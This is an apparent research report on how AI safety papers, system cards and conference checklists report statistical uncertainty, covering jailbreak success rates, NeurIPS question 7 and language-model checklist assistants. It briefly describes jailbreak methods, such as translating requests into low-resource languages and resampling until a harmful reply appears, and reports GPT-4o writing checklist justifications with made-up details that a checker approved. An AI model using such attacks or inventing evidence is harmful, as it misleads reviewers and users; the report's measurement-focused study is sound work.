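Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a hypothetical team whose new attack succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older one. To conclude that the new attack is better in general, and not just in this test, the team would at least need a significance test. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about whether the two rates measure the same thing. One study may send each request once, while another sends it many times and keeps the most harmful reply. The second method produces higher rates even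 if the attacks are equally effective, and a narrow interval around each rate would make the comparison look more trustworthy without fixing this. The paper's examples come from well-cited jailbreak papers, so the problem exists in prominent work, but selected examples can't show how common it is.

The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when they used a language model to judge whether the reply was specific and convincing. They also read the 50 replies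 selected for scoring from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

If all 150 cases are treated as independent, the 95% Wilson interval is about 1% to 7% for the lower rate and about 91% to 98% for the higher one. The two scoring methods differ by 93 points. A jailbreak paper could therefore include a correct interval for one method and still leave out nearly all of the uncertainty that matters, which comes from the choice of method.

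The number of attempts also had a large effect. In the main test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, one of the three models, and none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, still without a jailbreak, the language model judge counted half of the requests as successes. This fits simple probability, since a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the differences between their rates to be statistically significant. With 50 requests, a rate of 50% has an interval of about 37% to 63%, so many of the smaller differences between attacks on a single model could be chance.

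Some safety evaluations report uncertainty thoroughly. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares systems that screen prompts and replies for harmful content, gives 95% intervals for every detection rate on its leaderboard and widens them where prompts share a common source. It compares the leading systems using a test designed for paired yes-or-no results, with a stricter threshold because it makes many comparisons. Its developers ran most of the content moderation tests five times, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.74 percentage points. But they ran the jailbreak tests only once and assumed that repeated runs would vary as little.

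### System cards and model reports

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards or model cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Conferences don't review these documents, so audits of conference papers don't cover them.

The only count close to this question comes from Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. Kaur found only one result with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information about how the trials were related to interpret such a result properly. Kaur doesn't explain how the nine documents were chosen and is preparing the full audit as a separate work. The review also didn't count confidence intervals, which developers can report without the raw numbers, so the share of system cards with intervals remains unknown.

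The one result with exact numbers must be in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023), because Kaur lists that card among the nine documents and discusses its figures in detail. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and counted four (1.2%) for which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses. The rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience, was then between 0.2% and 1.2%.

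Other work on developers' reports looks at transparency more generally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside testers but give few details of their methods. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, rate safety evaluations as hard to reproduce because companies tend to publish only a summary statistic. They cite an index of AI companies' transparency, on which the average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100. Companies that leave out prompts and scoring methods may well leave out uncertainty intervals too, but neither paper counts how often they do.

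### Are safety papers different from other machine learning papers?

The available figures can't answer this, because nobody has applied the same rule to both groups.

| Source | Sample | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | naming a source of uncertainty | 94% |
| Navaie, pilot | 10 alignment papers | substantive discussion of remaining risk or limitations | 90% |
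| Navaie, second audit | 8 influential papers | some uncertainty accounting beyond generic limitations | 0% |
| Kaur | 9 developers' documents | exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials | 1 result |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 language model benchmark papers | an uncertainty estimate or test used to compare results | 16% |

Only the last row measures how often error bars, intervals and tests are reported, and it isn't specific to safety. The differences between its 16% and the 94% and 0% in other rows could come entirely from the coding rules, so they don't show whether safety researchers are unusually careful or unusually careless.

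Navaie writes that mainstream machine learning papers "routinely report confidence intervals or *p* values" but are weaker on deeper kinds of uncertainty, such as whether results hold in new settings. Counts across machine learning don't support the first claim, since most of the papers counted had no intervals or tests. If safety papers rarely report intervals, they are probably typical of the field.

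For safety benchmarks, the most reasonable guess is the 16% from Bean and colleagues. Their review covers similar papers, and the figure fits the impression of Yu and colleagues that results without intervals are typical. The two reviews also searched several of the same conferences, so some benchmarks probably appear in both. If Bean and colleagues' codes for individual papers are available, someone could use them to compare safety benchmarks with the rest under a single rule, without reading any new papers. The estimate would be rough, since if 80 of the 445 papers were about safety and 13 of them reported uncertainty, the interval for safety would be about 10% to 26%.

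The guess is weaker for other safety research. Only papers that train models can report a spread over training seeds. Interpretability papers often describe a mechanism inside one model and may have no single rate to put an interval on. A difference between safety papers and other papers could therefore reflect the mix of research types more than researchers' habits.

### What a full audit would need

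A suitable collection of papers already exists. Its compilers used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, covering everything accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, and the compilers obtained the full text of nearly all of these. By contrast, *Frontier Lag* (2026), a much larger audit of how papers describe the AI models they evaluate, included 18,574 papers but had usable full text for only 25.7%. A gap of that size could distort the results if reporting is more careful in freely available papers than in others.

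Most papers in a random sample from the collection would be of little use for studying how often models misbehave. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Red-teaming, dangerous capabilities, and scheming and deception total 375. Auditors could read all 375, drop those without experiments, and take random samples from the other categories. About 91% of the safety papers are from 2024 or later, and only nine are from 2019, so the collection can show recent practice but not a long trend.

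To find out whether safety papers differ from others, the auditors would need a comparison group. They could draw it from the other 53,000 or so papers in the collection, which the compilers also classified. For each safety paper, the auditors could choose a paper on another topic from the same conference and year and of the same type, such as a benchmark or a training method. With 375 papers in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the rates were 16% in one group and 24% in the other. Detecting smaller differences would require more papers.

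The coding form should keep apart the things that earlier reviews combined:

- whether the main result has an error bar, interval or test
- what kind of error bar it is, and whether the authors define it
- how many independent prompts the authors used, and how many attempts they made per prompt
- how many seeds they used, if they trained models
- whether they measured the judge's errors or compared several judges
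- whether they mention uncertainty only in words

Publishing each item separately is important because a combined score can hide what authors do. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, 71.9% of the full texts described how the researchers prompted the model, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools mentioned tool use, but only 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied. The last figure alone would suggest that authors disclose almost nothing. The audit is also a good precedent for registering predictions in advance. It predicted that most papers would not say whether they had switched on a model's reasoning mode, and specified that a disclosure rate of 50% or more would prove this wrong. The rate in abstracts was 2.2%.

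Two people should code every paper, including its figures and appendices, and publish how closely they agreed on each item. They would have to decide in advance whether to count material found only in an online repository. A language model could do a first pass over the text, as long as the auditors checked its results against papers coded by hand and looked at the plots themselves.

The collection contains only conference papers, so it leaves out AI safety research published as preprints, workshop papers and company reports. It includes just nine papers on AI control, the study of ways to keep an untrustworthy model from causing harm. System cards would need a separate audit that counts individual tests instead of documents, because a long system card can describe dozens of tests, and an interval for one shouldn't count as reporting uncertainty for all of them.

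The main audit would be manageable. If each paper took half an hour to code, each of the two coders would need about 375 hours to code 750 papers, or a little over nine weeks of full-time work.

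## What do conference checklists ask about statistical significance?

Several large AI conferences ask authors whether their papers report uncertainty. At NeurIPS, authors can answer Yes if their main experiments come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and No if they give a reason. The question was a single line in 2021 and now has nine guidelines. A paper can still meet the requirement without giving an interval for its main safety result.

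### How the NeurIPS question has changed

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe the first version, which grew out of repeated findings that machine learning papers left gaps in their accounts of experiments. After a trial with accepted papers from the 2018 conference, NeurIPS made the checklist compulsory in 2019. Authors completed it when they submitted a paper and again when they sent in the final version. Five of its items concern uncertainty:

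- the sample size, as part of describing the data
- the exact number of evaluation runs
- a clear definition of the measure or statistics in the results
- clearly defined error bars
- an average together with a measure of variation, such as the standard deviation

*The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), a revision from the following year, has no separate item for clearly defined error bars. It mentions error bars only as an example of how to show variation.

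In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs introduced a broader checklist that included ethics and effects on society. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) write that they wanted to place little burden on authors. Only one line in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) deals with uncertainty. It begins "Did you report error bars" and gives variation across random seeds as an example. NeurIPS no longer asked authors to define the bars or state the number of runs.

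Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, compares and criticizes the later wordings of the checklist question. By 2023, authors could report "other information about the statistical significance" of their experiments instead of error bars, so they could now answer Yes with only a significance test.

Question 7 of the NeurIPS checklist has had its present wording since 2024. Authors must say whether the paper has error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined", or else gives some other appropriate information about how statistically significant its results are. The text of the question and its guidelines is the same in the templates from NeurIPS in 2024 and NeurIPS (2026), apart from formatting, although NeurIPS added a question about the use of language models in between.

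| Year | What NeurIPS asked about uncertainty | Where authors gave their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | defined error bars, variation, number of runs, sample size | submission system |
| 2021 | error bars, for example across seeds | end of the submitted paper, optional in the final version |
| 2023 | error bars or other information about significance | submission system |
| 2024 and 2026 | error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about significance, with nine guidelines | end of the paper, including the published version |

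### What the guidelines require

For question 7, Not Applicable means that the paper has no experiments. The general instructions at the top of the checklist also allow this answer when the relevant information is "Not Available". An author who ran experiments but did not calculate error bars might therefore choose Not Applicable, although the correct answer to question 7 would be No.

Authors should answer Yes if their results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. A standard deviation reported only for a side experiment in an appendix is not enough. The guideline is easier to meet than the question itself, because unexplained error bars meet the guideline but are not "correctly defined", as the question requires.

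NeurIPS also asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. Otherwise a reader might assume that a bar covers the choice of test questions when it covers only the training seed. NeurIPS's examples, which suit papers that train models, are the split between training and test data, the model's starting weights, the random drawing of a parameter, and a complete rerun. They don't include the choice of prompts, the randomness in the replies, or the judge, which a team testing a finished model for harmful replies would more often need to name.

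The next guideline is that authors should say whether they calculated the uncertainty with a formula, a library function or a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the result changes. The choice can matter a great deal, as it does with the textbook and Wilson intervals when a model never misbehaves in a test. The choice of library also matters. By default, the standard deviation function in the Python library NumPy divides by the number of runs, while the one in pandas, another Python library, divides by the number of runs minus one. With three runs, NumPy's figure is 18% smaller.

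NeurIPS also asks authors to state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. For safety tests, the assumption that prompts are independent is often more important. Kaur, for example, corrects for prompts that come from the same template. The NeurIPS checklist mentions independence separately, under the question about limitations.

Readers should be able to tell whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, because an unlabeled standard error can make a method look far more stable than it is.

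In the NeurIPS guideline on the width of error bars, sigma means one standard deviation or one standard error, depending on what the bar shows. With normally distributed errors, a range of 1 sigma either way covers about 68% of cases, and 2 sigma about 95%. NeurIPS accepts 1-sigma bars if authors label them, so that readers don't mistake a 68% range for a 95% one. It prefers that authors who haven't verified normality report a "2-sigma error bar" instead of a "96% CI", so that they don't claim a coverage they can't justify. (The exact figure for 2 sigma is 95.4%, but both the 2024 and 2026 templates have 96%.)

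Even with perfectly normal errors, a range of two standard errors around the mean contains the true mean only about 88% of the time with five runs and 82% with three. This is because so few runs give a poor estimate of the standard error. The guidelines don't mention this problem, even though small numbers of runs are common in machine learning.

Symmetric error bars can also extend to impossible values. If a model gives a harmful reply to one of 50 prompts, the textbook 95% interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. NeurIPS warns authors not to show ranges like this. Cutting the bar off at zero would remove the impossible values, but the upper end, which matters most for a rare and serious harm, would still be too low. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.4% to 10.5%.

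Finally, authors who put error bars in tables or plots should explain in the text how they calculated them and refer to those tables or plots. This guards against unexplained intervals like those that Király and colleagues found at NeurIPS 2017.

### What question 7 leaves out

NeurIPS does not ask authors to justify their sample size. The closest it comes is a guideline on limitations, which encourages authors to consider whether they used only a few datasets or runs. Miller recommends a power analysis, which estimates whether a test is large enough to detect a difference of a given size. A team would need about 330 separate prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true misbehavior rates of 12% and 20%. A team that used 100 per model and found no significant difference could still answer Yes to question 7, because it had run a significance test.

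The checklists also omit multiple comparisons. If a team compares two equally safe models on 20 kinds of harm, using independent tests and a significance threshold of 0.05, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The team can then report only that result, with a correct p-value, and answer Yes on the checklist without saying how many comparisons it made.

Question 7 also doesn't cover mistakes by the judge. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, and the judge misses a tenth of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. The measured rate would then be about 4.7%. With 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval would be roughly 3.9% to 5.8%. A paper could follow every guideline in reporting that interval, even though it excludes the true rate of 2%.

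The guidelines also omit Miller's recommendations to cluster standard errors when questions are related and to compare models question by question when they answered the same questions.

### How a paper can answer Yes without an interval for its main claim

A hypothetical team trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The model complied with 12 of 100 requests before training and 3 of 100 different requests afterward. In the abstract, the team writes that the new model complies with only 3% of harmful requests. In the paper, they report a p-value of about 0.02 for the drop but no intervals.

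Yes is a truthful answer, since the paper reports a significance test for its main experiment. But the test only addresses whether the rate fell. The 95% Wilson interval for the new rate is about 1.0% to 8.5%, so the model might comply with nearly three times as many harmful requests as the abstract suggests.

Error bars can follow the guidelines closely and still leave out the same uncertainty. Suppose the team instead trains five models with different seeds and tests them all on the same 100 harmful requests, and the models fail on 2%, 3%, 3%, 3% and 4% of them. The paper reports 3.0% ± 0.3 and explains that the 0.3 is a standard error over training seeds, calculated with the usual formula, which assumes normal errors. This doesn't show how much the rate would change with other harmful requests, which most readers of the abstract would want to know. If the five models mostly fail on the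 same requests, that uncertainty is nearly as large as it would be for a single model.

Authors also decide which of their claims are the main ones. In a paper about a faster training method, they could put error bars on the training speed, mention a low rate of harmful replies as an added benefit without any measure of uncertainty, and still answer Yes.

### What happens to the answers

NeurIPS rejects papers without a full review if they lack the checklist, but not for answering No to question 7. Under the template, a No is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and one of its two examples is that error bars would take too much computation. That is a fair reason not to train a large model five times, but a poor one for leaving out a sampling interval for a rate of harmful replies, because a simple interval requires only the number of harmful replies, the number of prompts and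 a formula.

The template warns that reviewers will not look favorably on a No to the question of whether the abstract's claims match the results, or on a No from an experimental paper to the question about reproducibility. It gives no such warning for Question 7.

The instructions on justifications are also inconsistent. The template calls for one or two sentences after every answer, even Not Applicable, but as of April 2026 the separate NeurIPS guidelines page listed justifications as optional.

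Reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them can see the checklist answers. According to the template, reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the handbook from NeurIPS (2026) only tells them to "feel free to use" it. Reviewers score each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the review form has no separate entry for statistics or for the accuracy of the checklist. Authors can also put the evidence for a Yes in an appendix, which the template describes as "optional reading" for reviewers. The form doesn't require anyone to look for missing error bars, though a careful reviewer may well notice them.

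After a paper is accepted, its authors can revise their checklist answers before NeurIPS publishes them with the final version, so a published answer may differ from the one reviewers saw. In 2021, the program chairs encouraged authors to include the checklist in the final paper but did not require it. In 2023, authors entered their answers in OpenReview, the submission website, and final papers did not need a checklist (NeurIPS, 2023). An outside researcher can therefore compare answers with papers much more easily for 2024 than for 2023.

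### The Evaluations and Datasets track

Many safety benchmarks would fall under the conference's separate Evaluations and Datasets track, where papers also include the checklist. NeurIPS (2026) adds criteria for each kind of paper in its guidelines for the track's reviewers, and these criteria focus more on measurement than the main track's review form does. Reviewers of every submission should consider what the authors claim their evaluation shows.

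"Statistical soundness" is one of the criteria for papers that propose evaluation methods or metrics. For new benchmarks, reviewers assess how rigorously the authors designed the tasks, selected the items and set up the evaluation, and whether the benchmark allows reliable comparisons. A reviewer could reasonably object to missing intervals on any of these grounds, but the guidelines for benchmarks don't mention intervals. For red-teaming studies, reviewers assess how rigorous the method is and how clearly the authors describe it.

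Each kind of paper also has mandatory checks, on matters such as anonymity, code, access to data, a machine-readable description of each dataset, and fair pay for human participants. None of them concerns error bars, intervals or statistical tests. The organizers desk-rejected submissions whose dataset description was clearly missing or invalid, so they enforce documentation of the data more strictly than reporting of uncertainty in the results.

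### How other conferences word the question

AAAI asks separately about matters that NeurIPS combines. Its 2025 checklist asks authors whether they state the number of runs behind each result, whether they go beyond averages to include "measures of variation, confidence, or other distributional information", and whether they judge improvements with appropriate statistical tests. Authors can answer "partial" to the item on tests. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2023 conference has the same three items. Because each item has its own answer, a reader can tell whether a paper lacks error bars, a statistical test, or both.

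The main language processing conferences, including NAACL, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. NAACL's older *Reproducibility Checklist*, from 2021, resembles the early NeurIPS checklists and asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The current *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It asks whether a paper reports descriptive statistics, such as error bars, and whether readers can tell if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. This addresses the problem Bajgar and colleagues found in papers that gave only the best model's score.

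ACL Rolling Review also gives advice that suits safety tests better than NeurIPS's examples do. It suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. Like Wilson intervals, they remain usable when a model gives no harmful replies. A separate item on dataset size notes that a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one.

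ICML (2023) took a less formal approach. It adapted the 2022 NeurIPS checklist into guidelines that authors should check their own papers against, and asked reviewers to consider them too. IJCAI's 2026 reproducibility guidelines focus on whether someone else could repeat the work, and appear to have no item on error bars or statistical tests. In recent years, ICLR has encouraged authors to write a short reproducibility statement in their own words instead of answering set questions.

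| Conference | Wording on uncertainty | Mandatory? | Answers collected? | Answers published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | error bars or other information about significance | yes, on pain of desk rejection | yes, in the paper | yes |
| AAAI, 2025 | number of runs; variation or confidence; statistical tests | unconfirmed | yes | unconfirmed |
| ACL Rolling Review | descriptive statistics, such as error bars; maximum, mean or single run | yes, with desk rejection for systematic gaps | yes, in the submission form | unconfirmed |
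| ICML, 2023 | guidelines based on the NeurIPS 2022 checklist | authors check their own papers | apparently not | apparently not |
| IJCAI, 2026 | apparently none | no question to answer | no question to answer | no question to answer |
| ICLR, recent years | no set question | no | only as free text in the paper | only as free text in the paper |

A Yes means different things at different conferences. Under the ACL wording, authors could answer Yes if they reported a summary statistic, such as the mean over several experiments, and labeled it as a mean, even if they gave no measure of spread. At NeurIPS, they should answer No for the same paper. At AAAI, they could answer Yes to the item on the number of runs, if they stated that number, and No to the other two.

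## How do authors answer the question, and do the answers match the papers?

Authors answer Yes to most checklist questions, but less often to those about uncertainty. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to have clearly defined error bars in at most 64% of submissions. At four language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021, they claimed to give summary statistics, such as a mean and variance, in fewer than half. It is harder to say how many of these answers were true, because the most direct check of authors' answers concerned shared code, not error bars.

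### Answers at NeurIPS in 2019

NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019, when it first made the checklist compulsory. Pineau and colleagues report that authors claimed a clear description of the mathematical setting, algorithm or model for 97% of submissions, a description of how they ran their experiments for 89%, and a clear definition of the measures or statistics in their results for 87%. But they marked "clearly defined error bars" as Not Applicable for 36% and answered Yes or No for the rest, so they claimed error bars for at most 64%.

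Pineau and colleagues were surprised that so many authors considered error bars irrelevant. Theory papers explain only part of the 36% of submissions that marked error bars as Not Applicable, since 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. If 89% of submissions described how the authors ran experiments, at most 11% had none. Even if all of those marked error bars as Not Applicable, at least 25% of submissions, or roughly 1,700 papers, had experiments and did the same.

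Many of these authors may have answered in good faith. The 2019 item asked about clearly defined error bars, and an author whose plots had none could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to define. Authors can now answer Not Applicable to Question 7 only if their paper has no experiments, so the 36% is a poor guide to how they would answer today.

On many items, submissions answering Yes had a higher acceptance rate, and submissions answering No didn't have a higher rate on any item. But Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) point out in *Reproducibility in NLP* that on all but one of the items about results (which include error bars), submissions answering Yes had a below-average acceptance rate and those answering Not Applicable had an above-average one.

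Reviewers could have produced this pattern without penalizing error bars. Theorists answer Not Applicable to such items, so the same pattern would appear if reviewers accepted theory papers more often, even if they never looked at the checklist. Pineau and colleagues warn that a paper's topic could distort the comparison. They also found that the advantage of Not Applicable disappeared among papers whose reviewers considered the checklist useful.

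Only 34% of reviewers said the answers were useful for evaluating the submission, and those reviewers gave higher scores. A reviewer who likes a paper may rate its checklist answers more generously, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the answers helped.

### Answers at language processing conferences

Magnusson and colleagues analyzed 10,405 checklists from EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021. They started with 13,655 submissions and left out the 3,250 that authors had withdrawn or organizers had rejected without review. Across all items, 62.7% of the answers were Yes.

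Two checklist items concern uncertainty. Authors answered Yes to the item on summary statistics for fewer than half of submissions, but Yes was still the most common answer, so the share must be between about a third and a half. The other item, on the exact number of training and evaluation runs, appeared only at EMNLP 2021 and NAACL 2021, where authors answered Yes for at least half of submissions. Authors can state the number of runs in a sentence, even if they did only one run, but they need several runs to report a variance.

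The figure for summary statistics combines two questions. EMNLP 2020 and ACL 2021 asked how expected performance, or its mean and variance, depended on the number of settings the authors had tried. EMNLP 2021 and NAACL 2021 asked for any summary statistics of the results, such as a mean, a variance or error bars. The share of Yes answers changed by 27.3 points between the two EMNLP conferences, presumably upward, since the new wording was easier to satisfy. Apart from changes like this one, no item differed by more than 6.6 points between conferences.

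If ACL 2021 resembled EMNLP 2020, and NAACL 2021 resembled EMNLP 2021, then authors answered Yes to the stricter question for at most about 38% of submissions and to the looser one for at most about 65%. Reporting a mean alone was enough for a Yes to the looser question.

Magnusson and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tended to vary together. In one of the four main patterns, which accounts for 9.2% of the variation in answers, authors who reported running times and hardware tended not to report summary statistics or performance on validation data. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that these authors left statistics out because their experiments were too expensive to repeat many times.

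Papers with more Yes answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the answer to any single item made little difference. The overall acceptance rate was 39.4%. On average, the rate was 0.9 percentage points higher for submissions with a Yes on a given item and 0.7 points lower for those with a No.

Reviewers at NAACL and ACL in 2021 were more positive about the checklist than those at NeurIPS. They rated it very useful in 17.0% of cases and somewhat useful in 59.9%. These figures differ from the 34% at NeurIPS partly because the NeurIPS form also let reviewers say that they hadn't read the answers.

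### How accurate are the answers?

Pineau and colleagues say the 2019 program left open how accurately authors answered, but they have data on one item. Authors claimed to include code with about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Up to 28.5% of the Yes answers may therefore have been wrong, though the true figure could be lower because reviewers may have overlooked code in the supplementary files. Magnusson and colleagues apply the 71.5% confirmation rate to their own data, which would reduce the share of papers with code from 45.9% to about 33%.

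If the Yes answers on error bars were equally unreliable, the share of NeurIPS 2019 submissions with clearly defined error bars would drop from at most 64% to at most 46%. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error rate. Some authors at the language processing conferences answered Yes for code they only planned to release, and authors are unlikely to do that with error bars. However, whether an error bar is "clearly defined" is more a matter of judgment than whether a paper comes with code.

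Some authors probably answered the form without reading it. At the language processing conferences, authors answered Yes to every item for 664 submissions (6.4%). Careful authors would rarely do this, since one item applies only to papers that collected new data and others only to papers that compared many settings. The acceptance rates of these submissions were 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of the answers were false.

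However, careless answers may explain only part of the gap. An all-Yes checklist implies that the authors collected new data, and papers with new data had a lower acceptance rate anyway. This could account for about 3 points of the average 7-point gap for all-Yes submissions.

Authors also make mistakes in the other direction. Their comments on the form show that some answered No when an item did not apply to their work. On an error bar item, this would overstate how many experimental papers lacked error bars.

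Officially, authors have little to gain from a false Yes, because NeurIPS accepts a justified No. But a false Yes carries little risk if reviewers don't look for the evidence, and many don't. In 2019, 5,298 reviews noted that code was available, and the reviewers looked at it in 2,255 of those cases (43%). Checking for error bars takes much less effort than reading code, so reviewers may check for them more often. Magnusson and colleagues recommend publishing the answers to make authors more accountable, and ACL planned to start doing so in 2023.

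### A language model that checks the checklist

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that commented on authors' checklists before they submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2024. Authors volunteered to use it, and reviewers never saw the results. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the tool sent the language model GPT-4 the guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score, which the tool showed to authors as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement".

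Authors used the checklist tool 234 times, on 184 papers. They answered Yes to most questions, but a notable number answered No on error bars and on sharing code and data. So at least some authors are willing to admit that error bars are missing. These authors volunteered to use the tool, though, so they may be more conscientious than others, and they answered in private.

The tool gave every checklist "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got that rating on 12 or more. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about the tool being too strict. Even so, 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the tool said it gave useful suggestions.

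The tool was poorly suited to checking error bars. Goldberg and colleagues note that it did not check figures or tables, where authors usually put them. It also read only the first 15,000 words of long papers, so it could miss an appendix that explained how the authors calculated their error bars.

In 40 cases, authors ran the same paper through the tool again. They changed at least one answer in 22 of these cases, and three authors changed their answer on error bars from No to Yes. Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklists but not the papers, so it is unclear whether these three added error bars, realized that something already in the paper qualified, or changed only the answer.

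Authors changed their justifications far more often. In 39 of the 40 cases they rewrote at least one, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. But the tool did not always catch false details. Goldberg and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds using the tool's feedback, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The tool approved some new justifications that described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper or gave a placeholder web address for the code. A similarly false justification for question 7 might cite standard errors in an appendix that doesn't exist.

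The tool's verdicts were also somewhat unstable. When authors resubmitted a paper with the same answer and justification for a question, the verdict changed 19% of the time, though edits to the paper may have caused some of these changes.

A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but it could still give too much weight to the author's justification if it receives the justification along with the paper.

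### Students answer the checklist again

Three bachelor theses from TU Delft tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, in June 2026. They are much smaller than the conference studies, but they look at the current NeurIPS questions one by one. The students used the first 80 papers listed for the main track of NeurIPS 2024. Five readers from the project each answered the checklist themselves for 20 of these papers, and four pairs of readers had five papers in common.

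*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026) reports how well four pairs of readers agreed. On question 7, kappa was 1.0 for three pairs and 0.286 for the fourth, an average of 0.82. Each value comes from only five papers, so a kappa of 0.286 means that the two readers disagreed on at least two of them. The pairs therefore agreed on at most 18 of the 20 papers that two people read, and an agreement rate of 18 in 20 has a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%.

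Simeonova (2026), in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, compared Gemini's answers with the readers' answers. On question 7 they matched for 79% of the papers (95% interval about 69% to 86%), with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement averaged 85% over all 16 questions. It was highest on questions whose answers have an obvious place in the paper, such as the details of the experiments (99%), and lowest on the licenses of existing data and code (40%).

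Some of the mismatches on question 7 came from missing files rather than reading errors. Wielinga found that authors occasionally put the relevant information in a separate supplementary file. The model did not have these files, so it answered No.

Simeonova's two figures for question 7 also give a rough idea of how the answers were distributed. An agreement of 79% with a kappa of 0.64 implies that about 42% of the answers would have matched by chance. That figure would be much higher if nearly every paper had earned a Yes. A split of 55% Yes, 30% No and 15% Not Applicable would produce about 42%, though other splits would too. A substantial share of these papers, all accepted by NeurIPS, must therefore have received something other than the most common answer.

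The students compared the model with their own readers, not with the authors, so none of this shows whether the authors answered truthfully. Comparing the readers' answers with the authors' would be easy, since NeurIPS published the authors' answers with the same 80 papers, but it would give only a rough estimate. If 50 authors had answered Yes and the readers found no support for 10 of those answers, the 95% interval for the share of unsupported answers would be about 11% to 33%. Someone would also have to recheck the 10 papers, because the readers could have missed error bars in a figure or a supplementary file.

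For most of their tests, the students removed the authors' checklists from the papers before giving them to Gemini. Opritoiu (2026), in *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, tested what happens when the model can see the checklist and the checklist is wrong. The test had 30 cases:

| Checklist entry | Was it true? | Cases in which the model took its evidence from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
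| The paper links to its code | no | 8 of 10 |
| The paper describes its computing resources | no | 5 of 10 |
| The paper describes its experimental settings | yes | 0 of 10 |

With ten cases per row, the 95% intervals for the first two rates are wide, about 49% to 94% and 24% to 76%. Opritoiu also tried telling the model, in capital letters, not to rely on the author's answer. The model still drew on the checklist, but it reached the correct overall verdict in 24 of the 30 cases. If it got all ten true entries right, it caught 14 of the 20 false ones. The model relied entirely on the paper only when Opritoiu removed the checklist.

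Opritoiu did not test question 7. A false claim about error bars could be easier to catch than a false claim about code, because the evidence should be in the paper and the model doesn't have to follow a link. That makes the compute cases the closer comparison, and in those the model relied on the false entry half the time. Anyone using a language model to audit published checklists should therefore have it answer from the paper alone, then compare its answers with the authors'.

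### Comparing a justification with the results

A good justification gives the location of the evidence so that a reader can check it. The justifications in this table are invented, but they cover the main ways an author might answer question 7.

| Answer | Invented justification | Does the answer fit the guidelines? | What to check in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Table 1 gives 95% Wilson intervals for all refusal rates. Appendix B explains the method." | yes | whether the rate in the abstract has an interval |
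| Yes | "We report standard deviations over three seeds." | yes, if they cover the main results | what the seeds changed, and how wide a 95% interval would be |
| No | "Repeating the training runs would be too expensive." | yes | whether some results needed no extra runs to get an interval |
| No | "Our tables contain only scores." | yes, but it gives no reason | the number of test items, to estimate an interval |
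| Not Applicable | "We do not use error bars." | no, if the paper has experiments | whether the answer should be No |

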